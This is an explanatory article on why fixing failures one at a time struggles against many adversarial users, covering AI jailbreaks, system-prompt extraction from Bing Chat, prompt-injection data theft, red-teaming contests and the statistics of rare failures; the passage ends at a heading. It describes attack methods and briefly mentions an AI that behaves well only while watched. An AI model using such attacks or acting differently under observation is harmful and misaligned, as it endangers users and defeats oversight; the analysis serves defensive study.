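# The Limits of Fixing Failures One at a Time in Systems Probed by Many Adversarial Users

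## What does it mean to fix failures one at a time?

Find-and-fix is the practice of protecting a system by finding and blocking, one at a time, the ways people can make it misbehave. Makers of operating systems, online services and AI models all depend on it to some degree. A failure case is a specific input or sequence of actions that makes a system do what its maker meant to prevent. A patch is a change to code, training data, instructions or a filter that the maker makes in response to a known failure case. Security specialists have criticised find-and-fix since the early 1970s because they think it leaves the source of the failures in place. Some of these critics still waited for repairs before publishing the holes they had found, because attackers can use a known hole until it is fixed.

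If developers patch a bug that ordinary users run into, most of those users never run into another. But an adversarial user, meaning someone who deliberately tries to make a system break its rules, for any motive, looks for the next weakness. The larger the system's attack surface, which is the set of all inputs and actions through which someone can attack it, the more places there are to look. A pocket calculator has a small attack surface, while a chatbot's includes every text that a person can type into it.

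Microsoft's Bing Chat went through the whole cycle within days in February 2023. A student named Kevin Liu got the chatbot to reveal its standing instructions, which users normally could not see. His original prompt had stopped working by that Friday, according to an Ars Technica report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Liu guessed that Microsoft had made no more than "a slight content filter tweak". He then got the instructions out again with a different method, according to a copy of the same report on CCStartup. A second student, Marvin von Hagen, had also obtained them using his own method, according to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft's Bing Chat AI Provides Prompt Secrets Following Simple Hack* (2023). Microsoft's director of communications called the leaked text "part of an evolving list of controls" and said the company was still adjusting the list as more users interacted with the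 product, according to Update Gamers' *AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article* (2023).

Liu had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow kind of blocked behaviour, so a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range, is far more valuable to an attacker. Press reports at the time called Liu's discovery a prompt injection, but that term fits better when an attacker plants text in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it as an instruction. The victim may then be the person using the model.

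Prompt injection also goes through cycles of attack and repair. The security company Radware discovered an attack, called ZombieAgent, that could steal users' data from ChatGPT without the victim clicking on anything. OpenAI patched it in December 2025, according to OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026). SecurityBrief UK noted that Radware described ZombieAgent as an evolution of ShadowLeak, an earlier attack Radware had also reported. Two such attacks may belong to one family, a group of failure cases that share a cause, so that one repair could stop them all. The maker has to do some investigation to find out, because blocking only the reported input doesn't show what else the same cause can produce.

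### Five forms of patch

The oldest kind of patch is a change in code. A programmer rewrites the lines that mishandle an input, and the repair then applies to every input that passes through those lines, including ones nobody has tried. It does not fix the same mistake elsewhere in the program. With an AI model, a code change can alter only the software around the model, which controls which tools the model may call, which files it may open, and where it may send data. The model's own behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical weights, so a programmer has no faulty line to rewrite.

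A developer can change the model itself by adding training examples. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and training makes answers like the approved ones more likely. A patch can affect more than the behavior in the examples, since a model that has learned to avoid one sort of offensive remark tends to avoid similar ones too. However, the developer cannot control exactly how far the effect extends and can find out only by testing. Retention, which means that later changes do not undo earlier fixes, is also not guaranteed if the developer keeps training the model.

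Adding a sentence to the standing instructions is much quicker, because it takes effect at once and needs no retraining. WinBuzzer printed leaked instructions from Bing Chat, including one that barred replies violating the copyright in books or song lyrics and another that required the chatbot to decline jokes that could hurt a group of people. Such a sentence applies to whatever the model understands it to cover. Its weakness comes from how a language model processes text. Bing Chat's model processed the instructions and the user's messages as a single document, and relied only on its training to give the maker's words more weight than the user's.

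A filter rule works from outside the model, on what goes in or what comes out. It can be a list of forbidden phrases or a classifier, which is a separate, usually smaller AI system that judges whether to block a request or an answer. An episode from late 2023 shows how narrow a rule can be. Researchers, some of them from Google DeepMind, spent $200 to extract several megabytes of ChatGPT's training data, and 404 Media reported that the material included large amounts of personal information. ChatGPT then began treating that kind of request as a violation of OpenAI's terms of service. The block stopped the known attack but left the memorised text in the model, and The Verge Today's *AI researchers talked ChatGPT into coughing up some of its training data* (2023) names memorisation as one of the underlying vulnerabilities. A maker can widen a rule to catch variants, but the wider rule will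 also produce more false positives, which are harmless requests blocked by mistake.

Banning an account does not change the system. A ban stops one customer, or at least delays them until they open a new account, and it may deter others. But anyone else who has learned the failure case can still use it. Bans also work poorly against prompt injection, because the attack runs in the victim's account and the attacker may never have had one.

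Makers commonly use several of these safeguards at once, and imperfect safeguards can protect a system better together than any one of them could alone. Defence in depth means arranging them so that an attacker must defeat them all. The arrangement matters more than the number of safeguards. For example, five patches that all depend on recognising the same wording give very little depth, because one change of wording gets past all five.

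### The criticism from computer security

The US Air Force ran into the limits of patching when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's findings on the problem. Designers of commercial systems had assumed that users were well-meaning and that violations would be accidents. Because nobody had built the systems on a unified set of security principles, the panel saw "no way to make local patches" that would make up for the lack of one. The panel was also sceptical of "tiger teams", experts who tested systems by trying to break into them. This is now called red teaming, which means attacking one's own system, or hiring others to, in order to find failures before real attackers do. Every tiger team the panel knew of had succeeded. The panel reasoned that if one had failed,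 the only safe conclusion would have been that the system's security was unknown.

Paul Karger and Roger Schell, both Air Force officers, applied this to a real machine in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974). Multics was a time-sharing operating system sold by Honeywell that the Air Force was considering for the Pentagon. Security had been one of its design goals from the start, which made it a hard target by the standards of the day. Between March 1972 and June 1973, the team broke into it through its hardware, software and operating procedures, all with fairly modest effort.

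Their report, which summarised the Anderson panel's view, said that the insecurity of current systems was a fundamental weakness that "patches", "fix-ups" or "add-ons" could not correct. It added that a tiger team "can only show the existence of vulnerabilities but cannot prove their non-existence". The first argument is about design. If the way a system is built keeps producing holes, closing one leaves the rest. The second is a point of logic and applies to well-designed systems too, because testers who find nothing may have looked in the wrong places.

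Multics supplied some evidence for both. Honeywell was replacing the machine the team had attacked, and changes in the new hardware happened to close holes the team had reported, but a cursory look at Multics on the new machine turned up others. Karger and Schell also planted a trap door in the copy of Multics that MIT used for development. A trap door is a hidden way in that opens only to someone who knows its key, so ordinary testing has almost no chance of finding it. Karger and Schell recalled in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) that Honeywell then unknowingly shipped the trap door to the Pentagon. Nobody found it until about a year after the report came out, although the report contained a hint.

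The verdict depended heavily on who the users were. The 1974 report concluded that Multics, with certain enhancements, could serve a community in which everyone had clearance for at least Secret material and could be trusted not to attack the system. It rejected Multics for open use, where malicious users had to be expected, and recommended rebuilding it around a security kernel, a core small enough to prove correct. In a part of their 2002 retrospective titled "Security has gotten worse, not better", Karger and Schell wrote that vendors were now putting systems weaker than Multics into environments more exposed than any Multics had been judged fit for.

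Marcus Ranum, a firewall designer, gave the criticism its best-known slogans. In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, Ranum (2005) attacked "enumerating badness", the habit of listing everything known to be harmful and blocking it. A typical antivirus package of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs installed. Industry analysts estimated that 200 to 700 new threats appeared each month. Ranum thought it absurd to maintain the long list when the short one would do, and recommended default deny, which forbids everything that is not expressly allowed. This approach is practical only when the list of good things is short, as it is for the programs on one person's computer, but nobody could list all the legitimate questions that people bring to a chatbot.

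Another of the six ideas was "penetrate and patch", which Ranum wrote out as a small computer program. It looks for a hole, fixes it and looks again. When it finds no more holes, the programmer celebrates, eventually gets hacked anyway, and starts again. Ranum argued that if the method worked, Internet Explorer, then Microsoft's web browser, would have run out of security bugs. By his rough count, two or three had turned up every month for ten years, or between 240 and 360 in total. He added that programmers almost always fix faulty software by adding code rather than removing the bad code.

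The fullest reply came from another security firm, Errata Security. *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008) objected that the browser test would be fair only if development had stopped. Companies ship new code every day, and new code brings new bugs, so a steady stream of discoveries does not prove that the old fixes failed. This is a good objection to Ranum's test, but it does little to defend the method, because users are exposed to the bugs in new code too. The essay also predicted, without data, that ten years of repairs to frozen versions of a system would leave no vulnerabilities.

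Its more useful point was that a failure is evidence about a family of attacks, and a maker who patches only the single instance wastes that evidence. If a tester guesses a password, the owner should not only reset it but also change the password policy and keep auditing that policy. If a programming error lets a tester into a server, the owner should add protections that make the whole class of error harder to exploit.

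The critics also wanted known holes fixed. Karger and Schell delayed publication of their 1974 findings until all the penetrations they described had been repaired, and in 2002 they still granted that such testing "can identify some vulnerabilities for repair". Atwood, in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, a short commentary on Ranum's essay, accepted blocklists "in helper roles for spot fixes" but rejected them as a main defence. Cleaning up after each failure may also make financial sense for some firms. Hackling (2005), in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, mentioned a manufacturer that could cope with up to three days without its network and found an outage cheaper than better protection.

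### The criticism reaches chatbots

Scott Alexander applied the argument to AI in a December 2022 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He described a cycle in which a company trains its chatbot never to say offensive things, journalists trick the chatbot into saying them, and the company promises to do better. Alexander supposed that OpenAI had opened ChatGPT to the public partly so that people would find its failures for free, and was now training those failures away one at a time.

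Alexander did not think this amounted to "adding in a million special cases", because a model generalises from its examples, but was unsure how far it would generalise. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had tried to train a story-writing model to leave out violence, and by Alexander's account needed 6,000 examples of failure to halve the failure rate. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again, in which case the rate would keep falling but never reach zero. Alexander also expected some fixes to cause other failures, because punishing unhelpful answers would encourage false ones, and punishing false answers would encourage offensive ones.

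The essay's forecast was less gloomy than its reputation suggests. Alexander wrote that within months or years OpenAI might approach "the usual level of computer security", at which "Mossad and a few obsessives" could break the product and everyone else would use it as intended. That might be enough for chatbots, but not for a system in which a single failure would be disastrous, or for an AI that behaved well only while someone was watching.

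The essay discussed a chatbot that was a few weeks old and defended mainly by RLHF, so it is better evidence of how the argument began than of how well current safeguards work. The game it described continued for years. In November 2025, Olson reported in *AI's Next Smart Move Might Be Scrapping the Chatbot* that users could still jailbreak chatbots despite their guardrails, and that some companies were giving up open-ended chat because they worried about liability and loss of control.

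### Three claims to keep apart

Critics of find-and-fix tend to conflate three claims. Ranum's monthly counts concern speed, the claim that people find new failures faster than makers can fix them. Whether that is true depends on how many people are searching, how many failures there are to find, and how quickly the maker responds. Liu's second success with Bing Chat illustrates a claim about reach, that a fix for one failure does not carry over to its variants. This can be tested by attacking a patched system with variants and counting how many get through. Ranum's complaint about added code and Alexander's worry about going in circles both concern harm, the claim that accumulating fixes make the system worse by adding complexity, blocking harmless requests or undoing one another.

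Any one of these can hold without the others. A maker whose fixes never carry over to variants can still keep up if few people are attacking and each fix takes an hour. After thousands of fixes that carry over very well, a product may still turn away many of its honest users.

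## Why do many users find failures that the maker's testers missed?

A failure that testers never see can happen every day once enough people use a product. If each attempt triggers the failure with probability p, the chance that n attempts trigger it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The chance that one attempt doesn't trigger it is 1 − p, and the chance that none of the n attempts do is (1 − p)^n.

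If a failure happens once in a million attempts, a maker who runs 10,000 test queries has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A million user queries have a 63% chance of triggering it, and a billion will trigger it about 1,000 times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and produces one harmful output a day on average. At that rate, about 37% of days would have no harmful output, and about 26% would have two or more.

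By the same formula, if the maker runs 10,000 test queries without a failure, it can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A rate just under that limit would cause nearly 300 failures in a million queries. The maker would need about three million test queries to have a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-a-million failure at least once.

The formula treats every attempt as independent and equally likely to fail, which is only roughly true of a chatbot. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a chatbot can refuse the same request hundreds of times and then give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, none of them jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its single most probable answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request,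 it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Wording mattered too. The researchers had another model rephrase each request in 25 ordinary ways, with no attempt at trickery. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 went from just under one in a million to 19%. The models tested were mostly small, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current ones. But a tester who tries each request once, in one wording, can miss most of the failures that a large number of users will run into.

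### One attacker against ten thousand times the effort

An attacker looks for failures on purpose, and makers can hire people to do the same. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), asked whether a defender can win this race by testing much more than the attacker does. (This is not the Anderson of the 1972 Air Force study.)

In the example, a large product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and a tester needs a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

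With a million bugs to find, Paddy can expect to find one a year. Brian's 10 million hours are 1% of the billion that a particular bug takes on average, so he finds any given bug within the year with a probability of just under 1%. Anderson's printed totals do not follow from these assumptions:

| | As printed | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs Brian finds in a year | 100,000 | about 9,950 |
| Chance that he has found Paddy's bug after one year | 10% | about 1% |
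| Chance that he has found it after ten years | "he will find it" | about 9.5% |

The first two printed figures would be roughly right if Brian had 100 million hours a year. Even then, he would have only a 63% chance of finding Paddy's bug within ten years. The corrected figures strengthen Anderson's argument.

Brian loses because he has to find the particular bugs that Paddy has found, and Paddy can use any bug that Brian has missed. After one year Paddy has one bug, and Brian would need about 693 million hours, or 693,000 times Paddy's effort, to have an even chance of knowing about it. After ten years Paddy has about ten bugs, and the chance that Brian has found all of them is less than one in a billion. Anderson added that by then Brian would have sent so many reports that Microsoft would be ignoring them.

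Anderson considered three possible ways around this problem. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security. Paddy would then need 100 volunteers, or other attackers to swap discoveries with, but Brian's chance of knowing about a given bug would still be 1%. Second, a single repair might remove a large share of the dangerous bugs. Third, the maker might shrink the security-critical part of the system enough to search it completely. The second and third help Brian because they reduce the number of bugs instead of adding hours of searching.

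The example's weakest assumption is that all bugs are equally hard to find. In real software, some are much easier to find than others, and testers and attackers both tend to find those first. If Paddy's bug took 10 million hours to find on average instead of a billion, Brian would have a 63% chance of finding it within a year. So heavy testing protects against attackers who find only easy bugs, but much less against an attacker who is lucky or searches in an unusual way.

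### Forecasting failures from small tests

A maker cannot run a billion test queries, but may be able to estimate the results. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues proposed a way to do this even when no test query has produced a failure. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Their method starts with each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A tester who tries two queries once each may get two refusals, even if one query has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting a harmful answer and the other has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The method therefore uses the highest probabilities among the test queries to estimate how much higher the maximum would be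 in a larger set.

The researchers convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). For each of the ten highest scores, they calculate S, the fraction of test queries that score at least that high. Extreme value theory suggests that log S falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises, so they fit the line log S = aψ + b. The worst of n queries should score near the point where S = 1/n, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a. (Jones and colleagues print this formula with the sign of b reversed.) Converting that score back gives p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

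Suppose, for example, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the line continues, it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000, 1.7% for the worst in 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst in a million. The maker can therefore predict that some queries will fail fairly often, even though the test probably contained no failures.

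These forecasts also make the exposure formula more realistic by giving each query its own probability of failure. The chance of at least one failure becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single query is likely to fail.

The main tests of the method used requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, the share was 72%. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as accurate if the truth were anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Still, the method did better than a simpler one that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. It made the dangerous error of guessing too low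 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation, rather than the chance of any harmful answer. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, while a real one can be millions of times larger. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study the attackers a maker worries about most, those who change their approach in response to the model.

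Several papers from 2026 make the individual probabilities easier to measure. Angell and colleagues build a deliberately unsafe version of the model, collect its harmful answers, and discount each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. An answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely to give counts as one-thousandth of an answer. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repeated sampling to get matching results, but it requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models.

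*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, much as a one-in-a-billion event can consist of nine one-in-ten events in a row. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) keep shifting their sampling towards half-written answers that look more likely to end in a failure. Their method doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use techniques from physics and suggest combining precise estimates for a few prompts with the extrapolation by Jones and colleagues. They tested their own techniques only on a tiny model that writes children's stories.

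Better measurements do not help if the test set lacks a whole kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the forecast to real user prompts labelled toxic in a dataset, and measured how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested. In their example, a prompt type that appears once in a hundred million queries would probably be absent from a test set of a million, but would appear about a hundred times in a deployment of ten billion. If the model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on the rare type, no formula can recover the missing information. Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained the model so that its worst failures became easier to predict. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60 in their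 two main experiments, but they have tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

### Different people find different failures

Asking someone outside the test team may be the best way to find a kind of input that the team never thought of. Companies do this through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security holes. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne, a website that runs them for many companies.

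The number of bugs found in a programme grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10. Twice as many researchers corresponded to about 2.1 times as many bugs, and ten times as many to about 12.6 times as many. If the researchers had all searched in the same places, the later ones would mostly have found bugs that others had already reported, and the total would have levelled off. But each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in a given programme, and no single researcher found most of them.

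Maillart and colleagues explain this with an earlier theory of software testing, which treats each person's skills and habits of thought as a slightly different environment for the program. Someone who has run out of ideas finds little by working longer, but a newcomer brings new ones. Brian's 10 million hours would therefore uncover fewer failures if all his PhDs had the same training.

The correlation does not prove that extra researchers caused the extra discoveries, because a programme with many easy bugs or generous rewards would attract more people and also produce more reports. Those factors less easily explain the finding that individual researchers run out of bugs they can find. That finding supports the paper's advice to keep recruiting new researchers instead of trying to retain those who have already done well.

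Public contests now draw large crowds to attack AI models as well. The biggest one of 2025 ran from 8 March to 6 April and targeted AI agents, models that can take actions such as sending messages or making purchases. Its host, Gray Swan (2025), awarded $171,800 in prizes. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and every model failed repeatedly. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of producing at least one success.

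A second contest had similar results. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of failures to find. The rules gave attackers more information than usual, so success rates in real use should be lower.

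However, participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, despite about 12,000 attempts on that model. Each round also tests only the models and scenarios available at the time, so the organisers have kept repeating the contest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds through August 2026, followed by a three-week public bug bounty with larger prizes.

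### One person's discovery becomes everyone's

People post, sell or swap the failures they discover, and anyone who gets a copy can skip the independent search we have assumed so far. Sharing raises p itself. Suppose a failure comes up once in a million ordinary attempts, but a written-down version of it works half the time. If 1,000 people each try that version once, they will cause about 500 failures. Without sharing, that would take about 500 million attempts.

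The assumption that a copy works half the time is realistic. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks against the models they had originally beaten, those on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. Many also worked on other models. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models in the contest. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped with the analysis, highlighted the same one-way pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

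Sharing therefore makes the best searcher more important than the typical one. A million unskilled users who share nothing are dangerous mainly because one of them may get lucky, but if users share what they find, they can all use whatever the most skilled person has found. A larger crowd is also more likely to include someone exceptional. In the second contest, a few skilled participants had an outsized effect on the results. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. One participant supplied every attack in the largest group, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other people each supplied one of the next three groups.

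This is consistent with the finding that no single researcher dominates a bug bounty. Maillart and colleagues counted rewarded bugs, whereas the contests counted successful attacks, and one good idea can produce dozens of those. A varied crowd is good at finding many different failures, but a few experts can also find attacks that work almost everywhere.

Sharing can help the maker as well. The maker can read about a jailbreak posted on a public forum and patch it, so an attacker who wants to keep using one has a reason to tell few people. The contest organisers also gave each AI company the successful attacks against its own models.

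### Most users are not attackers

Many people can be trying to break a chatbot even though most of its users never do. Counting every query as an attack therefore exaggerates the danger, but if one user in 10,000 probes for weaknesses, a product with 100 million users has 10,000 people searching, about five times as many as took part in the 2025 contest.

A crowd of attackers can also fail. Willison (2026) described a challenge in which about 2,000 people tried to make an AI assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 leak a secret by emailing it. None of the 6,000 attempts worked. Willison took this as a sign that AI companies' training against prompt injection was having an effect, but warned that it was no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker.

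None of the 6,000 attempts produced a leak, so the success rate for attempts of this kind is probably below one in 2,000. At the 0.5% rate recorded for Claude Opus 4.5 in the earlier contest, there would have been about 30 leaks. But the participants made only about three attempts each, compared with roughly 900 each in the 2025 contest, so most of them cannot have had time to learn from their failures.

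Honest users also report faults to the maker, on a scale that no test team can match. How much this helps depends on how many of them report the faults they see. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million queries and 1% of the ordinary users who see it report it. The maker can then expect the first report after about 100 million queries, by which time the failure has happened about 100 times. A hundred occurrences are acceptable if the failure is a rude joke, but not if it is usable instructions for a weapon.

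Honest users also report mostly what they encounter in ordinary use. Someone who asks for recipes and help with emails is unlikely to stumble on an input that an attacker spent days constructing, and an attacker who gets a harmful answer doesn't want to report it. Victims of prompt injection would willingly report it, but they may not notice anything wrong. In 34 of the 41 scenarios in the second contest, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final message to the user gave no sign of it.

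## How much does each fix lower the chance of the next failure?

Fixing a bug lowers the chance of failure by the amount that bug contributed. Fixing a bug that one input in a thousand triggers therefore helps a million times more than fixing one that only one input in a billion triggers. Testers usually find the common bugs first, so early fixes help much more than later ones.

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, worked out how quickly the gains from successive fixes shrink. They wanted to explain why large programs become reliable so much more slowly than the theory for a single bug predicts.

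### From one bug to many

Suppose a program has one bug, which a random test triggers with probability E, and the maker fixes it as soon as it appears. The chance that the bug survives t tests is (1 − E)^t, which falls exponentially with t and is very close to e^(−Et) when E is small. A bug with E = 1/1,000 has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tests, a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000 and almost no chance of surviving 10,000.

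A large program has many bugs, each with its own E. After t tests, a bug's expected contribution to the failure rate is its chance of having survived multiplied by its chance E of appearing in the next test, or E·e^(−Et). This is small for common bugs, which have almost certainly been removed, and for very rare ones, which almost never appear. It is largest when E = 1/t, at about 0.37/t. So if the program started with N bugs, its expected failure rate after t tests is at most 0.37N/t, whatever the mix of common and rare bugs. Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield published this limit in 1996, when Brady, Anderson and Ball's paper was still unpublished.

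The limit is only a worst case, and how closely a real program follows it depends on the mix of common and rare bugs. Suppose there are equally many bugs in every tenfold band of rarity, as many that appear once in 10,000 tests as once in 100,000, and so on. The density of bugs with failure rate E is then k/E, where k is the number in each tenfold band divided by 2.3. The program's total failure rate is the integral of E × (k/E) × e^(−Et) over E. The two Es cancel, leaving the integral of k·e^(−Et), which is k/t. Each bug's chance of survival falls exponentially, but the program's failure rate falls only as 1/t, because there is always another group of bugs just rare enough to have survived so far.

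A small program shows the pattern. Suppose it starts with 60 bugs, ten each at one in a thousand, one in 10,000, and so on down to one in 100 million:

| Tests so far | Expected failure rate | Expected bugs left |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,100 | 43 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 21,000 | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 210,000 | 23 |

Between one row and the next, the maker fixes ten bugs and the failure rate falls to a tenth, so each fix lowers the rate by about 21% on average. This percentage stays the same, but the first ten of these fixes take 90,000 tests and the next ten take 900,000.

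In general, each fix lowers the failure rate by a fraction of about 1/k. If the program had 1,000 bugs in every band instead of ten, one fix would lower the rate by only about 0.2%.

The k/t law also means that a maker must double the total testing time to halve the failure rate. After one year of testing, halving the rate takes a second year, halving it again takes two more years, and a third halving takes another four. Safety engineers had a similar rule of thumb, that a program needs at least 10,000 hours of testing before anyone can expect it to run for 10,000 hours between failures. Brady and colleagues argued that this is the best a maker can hope for, and that the result will usually be worse.

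### The IBM data and the assumptions

The main evidence that real programs behave this way is Edward Adams's 1984 review of the bug history of IBM's mainframe software. The bugs varied enormously in how often they caused failures. About a third of them would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use on one machine. IBM knew about such bugs only because thousands of machines were running the software.

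Brady and colleagues reanalysed Adams's tables and concluded that Adams had misread what the tables measured. On their reading, the rarer bugs were spread roughly evenly across the bands, as the k/t law requires, but among the more common bugs the numbers rose more steeply with rarity. With that steeper distribution, the failure rate falls as one over the square root of t, so halving it takes four times as much total testing. The limit on the failure rate follows from arithmetic, but the claim that large programs stay close to k/t depends on data like these, which are more than 40 years old.

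The law also assumes that tests are drawn at random from the same mix of inputs that users will supply. Real testers concentrate on the parts they know. A team that runs t tests on one-tenth of a uniform program brings that tenth to the state it would have reached after 10t random tests of the whole, and leaves the rest untouched. The team will then measure a low failure rate that has almost no relation to the rate customers will see. Brady and colleagues had noticed in their own work that when a team handed a "tested" program to someone else, the new tester often found important bugs quickly.

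This matters even more for adversarial users, who deliberately choose inputs nobody has tried. The "Murphy's law" of the title is a proof that testing removes the smallest number of bugs consistent with passing the tests. The rest remain until someone uses the program differently. The k/t law therefore applies to ordinary users, and a maker who uses it to predict failures caused by attackers is likely to be too optimistic.

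Imperfect repairs weaken the result less. If only 85% of repairs work, a figure the paper takes from Adams, the failure rate still falls as 1/t but is about 18% higher than if they all did. New code is a bigger problem because it starts out with little testing. In the paper's analysis of programs assembled from well-tested components, the new parts soon account for most of the failures.

Finally, the law holds only when a program has many bugs. With only a few, the failure rate declines exponentially, as it does with a single bug. The same happens in a large program once testing has continued well beyond the point where the rarest bug is likely to have been found. In the 60-bug example, a billion tests would leave an expected failure rate of about one in 220 billion, nearly a thousand times lower than k/t, because the program would almost certainly have no bugs left.

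### Estimating what the next test will find

A maker cannot see how many rare bugs remain, but can estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a new one. The estimate is the number of bugs seen exactly once divided by the number of tests run. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this method during wartime codebreaking.

If any one of the n tests had come last, it would have revealed a new bug only when no other test had found the same bug. The share of tests that meet this condition is the number of bugs found only once, divided by n.

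Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies the estimate to software by treating the search for bugs like a biologist's search for new species. Suppose a tester runs 100,000 random tests and finds 60 different bugs, leaving each one in place so that it can turn up again. If 12 of the bugs appeared only once, the chance that the next test reveals a new bug is about 12 in 100,000, or one in 8,300. Another 10,000 tests should reveal about one more. If all 60 bugs had appeared many times, the estimate would be close to zero and the tester could reasonably stop.

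The estimate also gives a way to measure k. If the chance of a new discovery is k/t, the number of bugs seen exactly once should be k and stay roughly constant as testing continues. If a tester still has 12 such bugs after 200,000 tests, the chance of a new discovery is probably following k/t, and fixing the next bug will lower the failure rate by about a twelfth. If the number is falling, the tester is probably running out of new bugs to find.

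A tester who has found no bugs gets an estimate of zero, even though a later test could still find one. Böhme's approach avoids this by also counting other things that a test can discover, such as parts of the program that no earlier test had run. If tests keep reaching new parts, they may still reach a bug. Either way, the estimate applies only to the next test of the same kind, so an attacker with a new method has a different, unknown chance of success.

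### Each new bug costs more than the last

Böhme and Brandon Falk directly measured the rising effort needed to find new vulnerabilities in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020). Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. They ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time.

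Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs. But finding more bugs in the same time required multiplying the number of machines for each additional bug. For example, if each new bug found within 24 hours needed twice as many machines as the one before, finding ten more would take about 1,000 times as many machines.

The k/t law predicts this pattern. The number of bugs found grows with the logarithm of t, so finding each new bug multiplies the total testing needed by a constant factor. That factor is two when k is about 1.4, and it is smaller for a program with a larger k because there are more bugs to find.

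Repeating a defender's search takes an attacker little computing time, and faster machines will shorten it further, so a maker has good reason to run every publicly available tool before attackers do. However, Böhme and Falk compared lighter and heavier use of the same fuzzer. Their result does not predict the effect of a better search method, which may find in an afternoon what the old one would have needed centuries to find.

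### Are vulnerabilities sparse or dense?

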